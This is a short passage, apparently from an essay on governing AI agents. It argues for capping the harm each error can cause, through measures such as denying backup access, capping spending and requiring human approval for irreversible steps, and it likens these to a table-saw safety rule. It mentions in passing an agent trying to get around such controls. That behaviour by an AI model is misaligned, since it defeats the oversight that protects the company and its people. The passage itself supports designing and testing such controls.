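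A highly capable agent meets so few of the conditions that a maximum error rate would be hard to defend. Limits on the damage from each error are more promising. The proposed American rule for table saws, for example, limited how deeply the blade could cut someone who touched it. Similarly, a company could deny an agent access to the company's backups, cap its spending, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Testers would still have to check that the agent can't get around these controls, even when it or someone else is trying to.
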